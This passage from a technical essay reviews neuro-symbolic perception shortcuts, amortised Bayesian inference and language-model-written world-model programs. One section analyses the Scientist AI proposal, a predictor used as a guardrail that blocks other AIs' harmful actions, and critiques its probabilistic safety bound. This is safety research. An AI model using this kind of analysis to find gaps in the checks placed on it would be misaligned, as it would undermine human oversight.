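| Reconstruction | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Entropy penalty | 0.1 | 0.1 | 53.9 |
| Digit labels | 0.1 | 21.5 | 0.2 |
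| Entropy penalty and labels | 88.0 | 41.5 | 98.6 |
| All three | 96.2 | 47.2 | 98.5 |

No single remedy was enough, and no combination worked for all three methods. Reconstruction requires a decoder to redraw the image from the facts and extra variables for style. This discourages the network from giving two digits the same name but doesn't prevent it from swapping their names. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts* (Marconato and Teso, 2023) also discusses the limits of reconstruction and fact labels. In the worst case, ruling out every shortcut takes labels for every combination of facts, and 21 yes-or-no facts have 2,097,152 combinations.

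Training on several tasks at once did much better. With three digit pairs, models trained only to add scored 0 on identifying the digits, and models trained only to multiply scored between 38 and 78. Models trained to do both scored at least 98. However, the extra task has to distinguish digits that the first task leaves ambiguous. The sums and products of 4 and 5, and of 3 and 2, don't do this, because swapping 4 with 5 and 3 with 2 changes none of them. The survey is mistaken in suggesting that they leave only the correct reading.

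The survey's table covers ten remedies for shortcuts. On the driving dataset BDD-OIA, it lists four of them, including fact labels, as failing to prevent all shortcuts, and the other six as untested.

### Making the model unsure of its facts

If nothing settles what a variable means, the model should at least be unsure about it. Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues found in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) that leading neuro-symbolic models were confident about facts affected by shortcuts. Their method, BEARS, trains an ensemble of perception networks to answer accurately and rewards them for reading the facts differently.

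In the driving case, one network might report both pedestrians and red lights as red lights, while another reports both as pedestrians. When either is in view, averaging the networks' outputs gives "pedestrian" and "red light" a probability of 0.5 each. The networks agree on green lights, so the average probability of a green light stays near 0 or 1. The car still stops when it should, because it must stop for both pedestrians and red lights.

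BEARS has to average over whole combinations of facts. Given the bits 1 and 0, half the ensemble may read 10 and the other half 01, and both give the right exclusive-or. But a program that kept only a probability of 0.5 for each bit, and treated the bits as independent, would give 00 and 11 a probability of 0.25 each, leaving only 0.5 for the right answer. Many neuro-symbolic systems assume this independence, so a single perception network in one usually can't represent the ensemble's uncertainty.

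The BEARS paper reports better-calibrated predictions of facts for three neuro-symbolic methods on four datasets, including BDD-OIA. According to the survey, 5 to 10 networks are enough for BEARS in practice, and NeSyDM, a 2026 method that uses a single diffusion model, is calibrated at least as well. The survey and NeSyDM share an author, so an independent comparison would be useful.

This kind of uncertainty makes the ambulance safer but doesn't help it decide what to do. If it assigned a probability of 0.5 to a pedestrian being at every red light, it would have to wait at all of them. The uncertainty is more useful to developers, who can label the most uncertain facts first and so need fewer labels.

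### Vision-language models as perception

A large vision-language model has usually learned what "pedestrian" means before anyone connects it to a program, so it should swap names less often than a network trained only on answers, although fine-tuning on answers alone could bring the swaps back. Such models still make ordinary mistakes. According to the survey, they can get even basic concepts wrong, so using them to produce cheap fact labels may add a lot of noise.

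*Concept-RuleNet* (2025) uses a vision-language model to extract the concepts for its logical rules. It asks only for simple visual concepts, citing research showing that these models recognise attributes well but are worse at relations. A driving program also needs relations, such as whether a pedestrian is in the road or beside it. When the system asks for concepts, it also gives the model the correct category of each training image. This may help the model pick relevant concepts, but could also lead it to list what usually goes with the category instead of what is in the image.

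*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (2025) combines a vision-language model's perception with a program built from a few example images, and compares this with prompting the model directly. The results suggest that the program helps more when perception is less certain. In one puzzle, Qwen3-VL proposed a complicated rule when prompted directly and missed a simple one about round shapes. But the comparison scores final classifications, which can be correct even when the perceived facts are wrong.

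### Testing the perception network on its own

An auditor therefore has to test the perception network separately. This requires images that people have labeled with the relevant facts, and a table of how often the network reports each fact when it holds and when it doesn't.

A network's measured accuracy can be misleading if the test images are poorly chosen. Suppose an auditor checks 1,000 stops, 950 with only a red light and 50 with only a pedestrian. A network that always reports a red light and no pedestrian is right about `red_light` and `pedestrian` 95% of the time each, yet it misses all 50 pedestrians. The test should include many scenes with only a red light and many with only a pedestrian, and the auditor should check the results for each kind separately.

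The auditor should also check calibration for each fact. If the program's decisions depend on combinations of facts, the auditor should check the joint probabilities of those facts too, because two well-calibrated bits can still give the wrong probability for the answer, as the exclusive-or example shows.

If no labels are available, developers can train several networks on the same answers and compare the facts they output. If the networks disagree, the answers alone don't determine what those facts mean. However, the networks may agree even when the answers leave the meanings undetermined.

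The auditor would have to repeat the test whenever developers retrain the network, because a network that passed can fail after more training. In an experiment in *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023), DeepProbLog learned accurate facts for one task and then lost them while learning a second, because a shortcut gave high accuracy on both tasks.

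## Neural networks that do the inference

A perception network like the one in DeepProbLog helps define what `pedestrian` means, so its errors become errors in the model. Developers can instead write the whole model by hand and use a neural network only to compute the posterior. Researchers call this amortised inference, because one computationally intensive round of training makes inference fast for every later observation. An auditor can then read every variable and assumption in the model, although the agent's beliefs come from a network that nobody can read.

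### Learning from simulated nights

For the bridge program, the method has four steps:

1. Replace the `observe` line with a `sample` line, so that the program generates alarms as well as ice.
2. Run the program many times and record whether each simulated night had ice and an alarm.
3. Train a network to take the alarm as input and output a probability of ice. The loss for each night is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the simulated truth.
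4. When a real alarm sounds, give it to the network and use the output as the posterior.

Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, describe the same procedure for models in general. To see why it works, take 1,000 simulated nights. About 180 have ice and an alarm, and about 80 have an alarm but no ice. If the network gives ice a probability of q after an alarm, its total loss on these nights is

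−180 log q − 80 log(1 − q)

This is lowest when q is 180/260, or 0.69. The network never applies Bayes' rule, but the frequencies it learns from obey the rule. For any model,

average loss = average divergence from posterior to network output + a constant

This is the reversed divergence from the parcel example, which was hard to use because it needs samples from the posterior. Simulation supplies them, since the true value in each simulated pair is a draw from the posterior for that pair's observation. The form of the output still matters, because a network limited to independent normals would again put the parcels' overload risk at 0.08, when the exact answer is 0.15. Li and colleagues use normalising flows, networks that reshape a simple distribution into a complicated one.

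The gain in speed depends on how often the agent needs an answer. Suppose sampling takes a minute per observation, while a network takes two hours to train and then a hundredth of a second per observation. After about 120 observations, the network has taken less time, including training. For 20,000 observations, it takes just over two hours in total, while sampling takes two weeks. A robot waiting at a bridge benefits even more, because its developers can train the network before it sets out.

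### Errors that training leaves behind

The difference between the network's output and the exact answer is the amortisation error. Training minimises the average loss, so it does little to correct errors on rare observations. If the network gave ice a probability of 0.60 instead of 0.69 after an ordinary alarm, the average loss would rise by 0.0048. If it output 0.5 when the posterior was 0.99, the error would be much worse, but for an observation that occurs once in 10,000 simulations it would add only 0.00006 to the average loss.

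Hülskamp, Kobialka and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Do Prior-Data Fitted Networks Amortize Bayesian Inference?*, found this pattern in networks that read a table of data and predict the label of a new row. They kept a realistic generator for the table's inputs but produced the labels with a small Bayesian neural network. They could sample this network's posterior with 24 chains per task, which gave them a reference. The trained network came very close to the reference, and most of the remaining error was on table sizes that were rare in training. Networks trained on a uniform spread of sizes deviated on small tables, while those trained on a log-uniform spread, which favours small tables, deviated on large ones.

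Separately trained networks also still disagreed in places when the researchers made them larger. Averaging the outputs of several networks consistently improved predictions. If one network gives ice a probability of 0.60 and another gives 0.78, their average of 0.69 is right. If both give 0.5, the average is just as wrong, and comparing the networks doesn't reveal the error. Hülskamp and colleagues prove that the average error divides into a part due to disagreement and a part that remains after averaging, and that only the first can be measured without a reference. Their tests concern predictions, so they aren't direct evidence about beliefs in a named variable like `ice`.

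Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021) reported in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?* that every method they tested could produce overconfident posteriors, and that ensembles reduced the problem. *Towards Reliable Simulation-based Inference* (2026) still treats overconfidence as a concern. Researchers usually measure overconfidence by expected coverage, the share of simulated cases in which the true value falls inside a region that supposedly holds, for instance, 95% of the probability.

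Too few simulations can cause overconfidence. If a developer simulates only ten nights and three have alarms, there is a 33% chance that all three are icy. A network that fits them perfectly then outputs a probability of 1 for ice. Li and colleagues expect the opposite error, posteriors that are too wide, because the reversed divergence penalises a network for missing probable values. Both errors can happen because the penalty only covers values that appeared in the simulations.

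A tiny change in the input could also cause a large change in the network's output, and an auditor can use the program to test for this. Suppose the robot's thermometer has normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one degree. If the reading changes by 0.01 degrees, the log odds of a true temperature of 2 degrees against −2 degrees should change by exactly 0.04, whatever the prior. The auditor can make that change to the reading and check whether the network's log odds change by more than 0.04.

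The least predictable errors come from observations outside the simulated range. Suppose a program gives parcels a mean weight of 5 kilograms with a standard deviation of 1, the scale's errors also have a standard deviation of 1, and the scale shows 15. Exact inference gives a posterior mean of 10. This is probably wrong, because the reading is seven standard deviations from the program's prediction and the scale may be broken, but an auditor can still derive the 10 from the program's assumptions. A million training simulations would probably include no reading above 12, so a network trained on them would have to extrapolate, and its answer would depend on how it did so. *BayesFlow 2* (2026), which describes a software library for amortised inference, warns that such an output may not correspond to any coherent Bayesian update of the model.

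### Correcting the network against the program

Li and colleagues propose a workflow that uses the network when its answer seems trustworthy and slower methods otherwise. After the network passes simulation-based calibration, the software handles each real observation in up to three stages:

1. Measure how far the observation is from the simulated ones. If it is closer than the most distant 5% of them, accept the network's posterior.
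2. Otherwise, reweight the network's draws using the program's density, and accept the result if k-hat is at most 0.7.
3. If k-hat is higher, run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, starting its chains from the network's draws.

The scale reading of 15 would easily fail the first stage, since it is 7.1 standard deviations from the mean and the cutoff would be about 2. The weakness is that an observation that passes this stage never reaches the importance weights. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a familiar-looking observation doesn't guarantee a good posterior, and suggest going directly to the second stage when the density is quick to compute. An agent making a safety-critical decision should probably always go directly to the second stage.

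Suppose a badly trained network gives ice a probability of 0.4 after an alarm, which would lead the robot to cross the bridge. Reweighting the network's draws brings the probability back to 0.69, and the robot goes round.

Developers can also use the density during training. *Improving the Accuracy of Amortized Model Comparison with Self-Consistency* (2025) studies this for choosing between models. For an exact posterior, the ratio prior × likelihood ÷ posterior equals the evidence at every setting of the latent variables. Self-consistency training penalises a network when this ratio varies between settings. For the network that gives ice a probability of 0.4, the ratio is 0.18/0.4 = 0.45 with ice and 0.08/0.6 = 0.13 without. Developers can compute the penalty without knowing whether there was ice, so they could train on real alarms as well as simulated ones.

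### The same error inside the model

Suppose a neural network supplies the program's own probabilities, and it has learned the alternative numbers from the discussion of labels: a prior of 0.1 for ice, and alarm probabilities of 0.98 with ice and 0.18 without. Exact inference then gives ice a probability of 0.38 after an alarm. The importance weights are all equal and simulation-based calibration detects no error, because 0.38 is the correct posterior for this model. The model also gives the right overall frequency of alarms. To test whether 0.38 is right for the actual bridge, someone has to go there and look for ice.

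If a neural network only does the inference, software can use the program's density to correct it before anyone knows the outcome. A network that is part of the model has to be checked against observations of the world. *Attacking Bayes* (Feng, Rudner and colleagues, 2024) provides some evidence for the second point. It reports that Bayesian neural networks were highly vulnerable to deliberately altered inputs, and that this weakness in the model remained even when the posterior over the weights was computed more carefully, with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo.

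The asymmetry has limits. Simulation-based inference began as a way to handle the many scientific simulators that can generate data but can't compute the probability of a given observation. Without that probability, we can't compute importance weights. The table-reading networks have the same problem because nobody can compute the exact answer for the realistic priors used to train them, so Hülskamp and colleagues had to substitute a simpler source of labels.

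Correction also takes time and can fail. Reweighting can't restore ice if the network never proposes it, k-hat tends to rise with the number of latent variables, and a robot may not have time to run Hamiltonian Monte Carlo. Even a successful correction only recovers the program's posterior, which may be wrong about the bridge. Dreamer's encoder is also an inference network, but it is trained together with a neural model, so correcting it gives more accurate probabilities for variables that still have no known meaning. The asymmetry is therefore a good reason to prefer networks in the inference, provided people wrote the model and software can compute its density.

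### Scientist AI

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI that would explain observations and answer questions without pursuing goals. It could serve as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), from Bengio's research organisation LawZero and several universities, set out a mathematical case for Scientist AI's central component.

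The variables are true-or-false statements in natural language, such as "it will rain in Montreal on a certain day". Each causal model is a program that describes how the variables depend on one another. A prior over these models and a dataset together define a posterior. A neural network called the Predictor takes a question and some context, and outputs an approximation to that posterior. In principle, the network does only the inference. But the posterior covers every causal model that the programming language can express, and nobody can compute it, so an auditor can't check the Predictor's output against it.

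Before training, software must mark each record as a fact or as a communication act, meaning that someone said something. Facts are direct measurements, outputs of computations, and proven statements. If a neighbour writes that the bridge is icy, the dataset records only that the neighbour wrote it. Whether the bridge is icy becomes a latent variable, and the message is evidence about it, as the alarm was. This marking is meant to keep the Predictor from imitating people, including their goals and deceptions.

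A second network, the Explainer, proposes latent statements relevant to a question. When someone has made a claim, the Explainer must include the statement that the claim is true. The Predictor assigns probabilities, which the system uses to average over the possibilities. For a question about a slip, the Explainer might propose "the bridge is icy", and the system would average the slip rates with and without ice, as the bridge program does.

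Bengio and colleagues give requirements for the software that prepares the data but no algorithm. A lot depends on this software, because whoever builds it will have to decide which textbook claims count as verified facts. One of their examples of such a fact is that the Earth orbits the Sun. They also leave open the exact prior and the training objective, though the objective must, among other requirements, have the posterior as its unique minimum, give real weight to questions about harm, and never favour a Predictor because of the effects its answers would have. Their paper is theoretical, and they leave empirical tests to future work.

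Their case for accuracy runs as follows:

1. Separating facts from communication acts gives the Predictor a well-defined target.
2. One latent fact can explain many people's messages, so the best explanations of the data will usually include such facts.
3. With enough computation, the Predictor approaches the posterior.
4. Confident errors therefore become rare.

The last step has a short proof. A failure occurs when the Predictor gives a statement a probability above 0.95 but the posterior is below 0.90. Every failure requires an error of more than 0.05, so if the Predictor converges to the posterior on nearly all questions, failures disappear on those questions. The proof is valid, but it assumes this convergence, which is the part most in need of evidence. The argument also assumes that the prior includes a correct causal model, which rules out misspecification. It still allows overconfidence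 on rare questions, where amortised inference is already weakest.

### Why a dangerous Predictor should be rare

The safety argument is about Predictors that have not yet converged. The guardrail withholds any answer that, by the Predictor's estimate, would raise the log odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount. A Predictor counts as dangerous if deploying it with this guardrail would still raise the log odds of the harm too much, compared with never answering.

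Bengio and colleagues group all possible Predictors into bands with similar training loss. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band at random initialisation, and let C be the most by which training can multiply the share within a band. After training, the dangerous share of each band is at most C × R. Averaging over the bands gives

probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor ≤ C × R

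If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the bound is one in a million. If C is a billion, the bound is 1, which is uninformative. Bengio and colleagues accept that neither number can be directly computed in practice. They expect R to be small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, and C to be small because training never rewards the Predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. But the theorem assumes a limit on C rather than deriving one from this feature of training.

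Bengio and colleagues illustrate R with a mental-health chatbot whose guardrail has to misjudge 100 exchanges with each of 100 users. If 1% of Predictors make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all 10,000 is 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. They present this as a rough illustration and say the theorem does not need independence, but the number is so small only because the example assumes it. If a single misunderstanding caused all 10,000 errors, the share would be 1%. Reasoning shortcuts can cause repeated errors in this way, as when a network that has learned to report pedestrians as red lights makes the same mistake in every scene with a pedestrian. The possibility that errors share a cause seems to me the most serious gap in the argument. Testers could refute the claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar losses, but a failed search would not confirm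 it.

The wider argument also depends on the exact posterior being safe behind the guardrail, which a limit on each answer does not ensure. If 100 answers each raise the log odds of a harm by 0.1 and the increases add up, the odds rise by a factor of about 22,000, which turns a one-in-a-million risk into about 2%. The paper does not cover misuse, hostile inputs or honest mistakes caused by lack of data.

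### What an auditor can inspect without a program

An auditor of Scientist AI could read the statements that the Explainer proposes, add a supposed fact to the context, and see how the answer changes. The auditor could also check whether the answers are consistent. If the Predictor gives a probability of 0.69 for ice, and slip probabilities of 0.3 with ice and 0.01 without it, its direct answer for a slip should be 0.21. An answer of 0.05 would reveal a fault. But if the Predictor also lowered the probability of ice to 0.14, the answers would be consistent even though they were wrong.

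Bengio and colleagues suggest further tests, such as rewording or translating a statement to see whether its probability stays the same, and comparing the probabilities of "the bridge is icy" and "someone wrote that the bridge is icy". An auditor could also check calibration on questions whose answers later become known. That works for rain in Montreal but not for people's intentions, and would take far too long for rare disasters.

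But the auditor can't repeat the computation with different software, because there is no written model to run. The Explainer's statements also aren't guaranteed to include everything the network has learned. Bengio and colleagues concede that some of its internal representations might not be expressible as statements, and they consider the problem of eliciting latent knowledge only partly solved.

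### Training language models on program posteriors

Programs can also supply the training data for a network, and are not used after that. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, had a language model invent scenarios about sport, healthcare and other subjects and write each one as a Pyro program. A typical scenario gives a few match results, and the question is how strong a player is. Software then ran inference on the programs to compute posteriors for 59,633 questions about 14,912 scenarios.

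The researchers then fine-tuned two small language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2-7B, on more than 10,000 of the scenarios. The models answer on a scale from 0 to 100, and training moves the probabilities they assign to these numbers towards the program's posterior. This is amortised inference with text as the observation, except that the network learns from whole posteriors instead of single simulated truths. Zhang and colleagues also tried training on simulated truths, which are much easier to produce, but this gave worse accuracy and calibration.

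The fine-tuned models came closer to the programs' answers on new scenarios, including ones with unfamiliar patterns of evidence. A model trained only on sport also improved on healthcare. The fit (R²) between Llama's answers and people's answers to sports questions rose from 0.51 to 0.78, about the same as for programs written for those scenarios.

Zhang and colleagues also tested calibration on standard multiple-choice questions. The table shows Llama's average gap between confidence and accuracy, where 0 is perfect. Temperature scaling is a simple alternative that adjusts a model's confidence with one number fitted to each dataset.

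| Test | Original | Fine-tuned | Original, scaled | Fine-tuned, scaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.281 | 0.112 | 0.100 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.462 | 0.275 | 0.245 | 0.223 |
| HellaSwag | 0.196 | 0.064 | 0.023 | 0.032 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.158 | 0.058 | 0.062 | 0.051 |
| Winogrande | 0.289 | 0.094 | 0.126 | 0.080 |

Fine-tuning more than halved the gap on four of the five tests, and accuracy rose by 1 to 4 percentage points. Temperature scaling alone did better than fine-tuning alone on three tests, and combining the two was best on all but HellaSwag. But temperature scaling needs a set of answered questions from each dataset, which an agent in a new situation won't have.

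The comparison with the programs is harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, was further from the programs' posteriors than the original Llama was. Zhang and colleagues treat those posteriors as the truth, but a language model wrote the programs, so the gap could come from errors in Gemini's reasoning or from different assumptions about the scenario. They checked some of the programs against published ones and against human answers, and call for more audits of the rest.

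When the fine-tuned model answers a new question, it outputs a distribution without a program behind it. An auditor who doubts the answer could ask a language model to write a program for that question, run inference on it and compare the two posteriors, but would then have to check the program.

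## World models that language models write as programs

Zhang and colleagues had a language model write Pyro programs, but used them only as training data. An agent could also keep such a program and run it as its world model. People would no longer have to write the model by hand, and an auditor could still read the code. But a language model would have chosen the rules and often the names in it.

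Software gives a language model some recorded experience, and the language model proposes code that would predict it. The software runs the code against the record, scores it, and returns the failed predictions so that the language model can revise the code. This loop repeats, and the software discards candidates that score badly.

*From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) is an early example of combining language models with probabilistic programs. There are far too many possible programs to try them all, and Curtis, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Guided Probabilistic Program Induction for POMDP Model Estimation*, count it among the projects that use a language model's knowledge to narrow the search. In WorldCoder (2024), a language model writes one Python program for the agent's whole environment and repairs it until the program predicts the record well.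 Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *PoE-World*, credit WorldCoder with learning from little data but say it struggles beyond simple grid worlds because it must find one large program that explains everything.

### What the score rewards

The choice of score decides which of a program's probabilities have any evidence behind them. Suppose the robot has crossed the icy bridge 40 times and slipped 12 times, and a language model proposes three programs:

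| Program | Exact matches, on average | Coverage | Log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never slips | 28 of 40 | 70% | −∞ |
| Slips with probability 0.3 | 23 of 40 | 100% | −24.4 |
| Slips with probability 0.9 | 14 of 40 | 100% | −65.7 |

Counting exact matches favours the program that gives slips zero probability. Coverage, the share of recorded outcomes to which a program gives any probability, is lower for that program, but it doesn't distinguish a slip probability of 0.3 from one of 0.9, and only likelihood favours 0.3. Exact matching works well in a deterministic game, where a correct program predicts every outcome, but it is unreliable when outcomes depend on chance.

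### PoE-World's product of small programs

PoE-World replaces WorldCoder's single program with hundreds of small ones, each covering one attribute of one type of object. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, for example, one program sets the player's horizontal speed to −1 if the player does nothing while on a conveyor belt. To write the programs, GPT-4o lists possible reasons for a change in the record, then turns each reason into Python.

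The code is deterministic, because Piriyakulkij and colleagues found this much more effective than asking for probabilistic programs. An interpreter then adds uncertainty by putting most of the probability on the value the code sets and a little on the alternatives. If the code doesn't set an attribute, the interpreter gives every value of that attribute the same probability.

The world model multiplies these distributions together, each raised to the power of its program's weight θ:

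P(next value | history) = p₁^θ₁ × p₂^θ₂ × … × pₙ^θₙ ÷ Z

Z is the sum of the product over all possible values, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. The software computes Z separately for each attribute, which is possible only because the model treats the attributes as independent given the history.

To see how much one program matters, compare two possible values, a and b. Z cancels out, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

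log odds of a against b = sum over all programs of θᵢ × log(pᵢ(a) ÷ pᵢ(b))

Each program contributes one term, which is zero if the program doesn't set the attribute. For example, suppose the speed can be any whole number from −2 to 2. A walking program sets it to −2 and has a weight of 1, and a belt program sets it to −1 and has a weight of 0.5. Each program gives the value it sets a probability of 0.9 and the other four 0.025 each, so the value it sets is 36 times as likely as any other. The walking program multiplies the odds of −2 by 36. Because the belt program has a weight of 0.5, it multiplies the odds of −1 by the square root of 36, which is 6.

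| Programs that apply | Speed −2 | Speed −1 | Each other speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking | 0.90 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Belt | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

An auditor can measure any program's influence on a prediction in this way, by setting its weight to zero and computing the prediction again.

The software chooses the weights by following the gradient of the log-likelihood. For each recorded step, the slope with respect to θᵢ is

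log pᵢ(actual value) − average of log pᵢ under the combined prediction

A program therefore gains weight when it gives the actual value more probability than expected under the combined prediction. If the player moves at −2 in 80% of the cases that the walking program covers, and no other program applies, the best weight is 0.77, because 36^0.77 is about 16 and 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8. The software deletes programs with weights below 0.01. At that weight, the walking program would change the odds by less than 4%.

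### Pong and Montezuma's Revenge

PoE-World learned each game from a demonstration of under 1,000 frames, then played for at most 3,000 more steps. Piriyakulkij and colleagues also tested it, without a new demonstration, on a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents and on a rearranged level of Montezuma's Revenge. The main neural baseline was PPO, which trains a network to choose actions by trial and error and has no world model. A Pong score is the player's points minus the opponent's, in a game to 21.

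| Agent | Pong | Altered Pong | Montezuma | Altered Montezuma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoE-World | −12.3 | −13.7 | 100 | 100 |
| WorldCoder, same planner | −17.0 | −19.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model choosing actions | −20.0 | −20.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 100,000 steps | −21.0 | −18.7 | 0 | 0 |
| PPO, 20 million steps | 17.0 | 1.3 | 0 | 0 |

PoE-World learned much faster than PPO, but it lost at Pong by 12 points, and PPO won easily with enough practice. The 100 points in Montezuma's Revenge are for collecting one key, which PPO never did. PoE-World's planner reached the key in 5 of 9 attempts, and in 4 of 9 on the altered level. The scores of 100 don't reflect the failed attempts because the researchers counted repeated attempts as part of training.

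The model was also far from an accurate copy of the game. On random frames from Montezuma's Revenge, it predicted 76% of the attributes of moving objects correctly, compared with 58% for WorldCoder. It got the entire next scene right 31% of the time, compared with 10% for WorldCoder.

A second set of generated functions rules out impossible scenes, such as a player whose feet are not level with the conveyor belt beneath them. Without these constraints, the planner reached the key in only 2 of 9 attempts on either level, but a developer checking only prediction accuracy would have missed their importance, because the share of scenes predicted correctly hardly changed.

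### Programs with hidden variables

PoE-World has no hidden variables. It predicts from the full history of observations, because adding a hidden variable would change the input to every small program. POMDP Coder, a system by Curtis and colleagues, does include hidden variables. It uses a language model to write four short Pyro programs, which describe the starting state, the effect of each action, what the agent observes and the reward. The agent represents its belief as a set of sampled states and updates it after every observation, so an auditor can read off how probable the agent considers each hidden state.

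In a textbook example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent that listens hears it behind the correct door with probability 0.85. If the agent hears the tiger on the left twice, the probability that it is there rises from 0.5 to 0.97. If the language model had written 0.6 instead of 0.85, the probability would rise only to 0.69. Both programs allow every possible observation, so both have perfect coverage, the score that POMDP Coder uses. That score would therefore not lead the search to replace 0.6.

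Curtis and colleagues tried scores that compare whole distributions, but found them more prone to overfitting and harder for the language model to learn from. They acknowledge that coverage indirectly rewards overly broad distributions. This is a serious weakness for an overseer, because the numbers in the code look like measurements but may only be the language model's guesses.

Low coverage shows that a program is too narrow. Curtis and colleagues tested POMDP Coder on two textbook problems and five small grid worlds, with ten human demonstrations of each. After the demonstration stage, the programs for the effects of actions covered all the training and test data. In a task where the agent must find a key and unlock a door, the program for the starting state covered 88% of the training cases but only 24% of the test cases. In the other 76% of test cases, the program gave the true starting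 state a probability of zero or close to it, which later observations usually can't correct. POMDP Coder revises its programs between episodes, which can repair such gaps.

Curtis and colleagues report that POMDP Coder matched or beat every baseline in all seven simulated tasks. The only neural baseline was a language model that chose actions directly. It often got stuck in loops and tried to move through obstacles. The other baselines were a table of observed frequencies and a dictionary of the demonstrators' actions, neither of which worked from unfamiliar starting states.

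A Boston Dynamics robot also used the system to search for an apple. From ten demonstrations, POMDP Coder learned that the apple was always on a certain type of furniture. Curtis and colleagues report that the robot searched more efficiently with this learned belief than with a uniform one, which treated every position in the room as equally likely. With the uniform belief, the robot still found the apple in all ten runs in a small room and in eight of ten in a large one.

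### A distribution over rules

POMDP Coder's belief covers the apple's location but not whether its own program is right. Colas, Mills and colleagues (2025), in *Language and Experience*, approximate a posterior over the programs themselves. Their agent plays simple video games made of coloured squares and has to work out the rules, for instance that touching yellow is fatal. It learns from its own play and from a message written by an earlier player. Each candidate theory is a complete program in a small language for describing games, and Bayes' rule combines the evidence:

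P(theory | play, advice) ∝ P(play | theory) × P(advice | theory) × P(theory)

- The prior favours theories with few rules. Each pair of object types has a 0.25 chance of interacting, for example.
- To get the likelihood of the play, the software repeats the agent's actions 20 times under the theory and counts how often each observed event happens.
- To get the likelihood of the advice, a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, reads the theory and computes how probable it would be to write exactly that message.

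The last of these needs the most scrutiny. Colas and colleagues concede that a language model is not an accurate model of a human adviser, but argue that only the relative likelihoods matter. That is true, but the relative likelihoods determine the posterior, so small quirks in how the language model writes could make the agent nearly certain. If each word of a 50-word message were 20% more probable under one theory than under another, the message would favour the first theory by about 9,100 to 1.

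With only five types of object, there are more than 10²⁰ possible theories. The agent keeps 20 weighted theories at a time and improves them by changing one rule and deciding whether to accept the change. Half of the proposal probability comes from the language model, which reads the advice and answers multiple-choice questions about the rules, and half comes from a fixed procedure that does not use the model.

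The acceptance formula in the paper compares only the posterior probabilities of the old and new theories. This is correct if the software is as likely to propose a change as to propose undoing it, but proposals based on advice deliberately favor some changes over their reversals. If two rules should each have a probability of 0.5, but the software proposes the first three times as often as the second, it will hold the first rule 75% of the time under the formula as printed. Multiplying the ratio of posterior probabilities by the probability of the reverse proposal and dividing by the probability of the forward one would correct this.

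The agent solved all ten games in the test within ten lives, and the median human player solved nine. Double DQN, a neural network that learns by trial and error, didn't complete any level in ten lives, though such networks normally need far more practice than that. Llama on its own completed only the first level in three games and no levels in the other seven. Human advice cut the median number of attempts the agent needed from 2.5 to 1.25.

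Bad advice also affected how players behaved. About 11% of the human messages contained an error, and in one game a person and the agent both received a false warning about harmless green blocks. Other players touched the blocks about five times in the first three episodes, but these two avoided them completely and so did not test the warning.

### OPINE-World and ARC-AGI-3

*OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) works with less prior information, using ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without rules, goals or names for the objects. Claude Opus 4.8 writes Python code that picks out objects from the screen, predicts the effect of each action, plans and recognises success. The software checks the program against every recorded step, and any mismatch prompts a rewrite.

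Beside the program, OPINE-World keeps notes in ordinary language and a table of counts for each combination of object type, action and situation. It starts every count at 1, which gives

probability of an effect = (1 + times seen) ÷ (number of possible effects + number of trials)

Suppose a character tried to move right ten times, moved six times and stayed put four times. The predicted probability of moving is 7/12, or 0.58. Since the games are deterministic, a mixed result suggests that the model is missing a distinction. If a wall blocked the character each time it stayed put, splitting the trials by whether a wall was present gives probabilities of 0.88 without a wall and 0.17 with one. The agent uses the table to choose which objects to experiment with next.

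This method requires games without randomness. On the icy bridge, 12 slips in 40 crossings would also look like a missing distinction, and a deterministic program could reproduce the record only by tying each slip to some incidental detail. Courtis and colleagues state that random environments are outside the system's scope.

For each level, ARC-AGI-3 divides a human's number of actions by the agent's and squares the result, so an agent that takes twice as many actions as the human earns a quarter of the credit. OPINE-World scored 78.4% on the 25 public games and completed 20 of them. The language model it uses scored 1.5% on its own. Without the table of counts, OPINE-World scored 58.2% and completed 12 games. It often failed because it kept rearranging familiar objects and never tried the interaction that mattered. NVIDIA's NOOA reportedly scored 85.1%, but with a stronger language model.

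These scores are for public games, which developers can study while they build a system, so they aren't comparable with scores on the games the organisers hold back. They are also weak evidence on whether programs make better world models than neural networks, because none of the four papers compares its programs with a neural world model, such as Dreamer, trained on the same experience.

### Rules the language model never proposes

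Weighing several programs against each other, as in the earlier discussion of structural uncertainty, helps only if one of them is close to the truth. Here a language model writes the programs, so if it overlooks something important, they may all be far from the truth.

| System | What it keeps | What it is uncertain about | What happens to a rule that the language model never proposes |
|---|---|---|---|
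| PoE-World | one weighted product of programs | the next value of each attribute | it is absent, and the prediction is uniform if no other program applies |
| POMDP Coder | the best program for each of four parts | the hidden state | it is absent |
| Colas and colleagues' agent | 20 weighted theories | which rules are true | the fixed procedure can still propose it |
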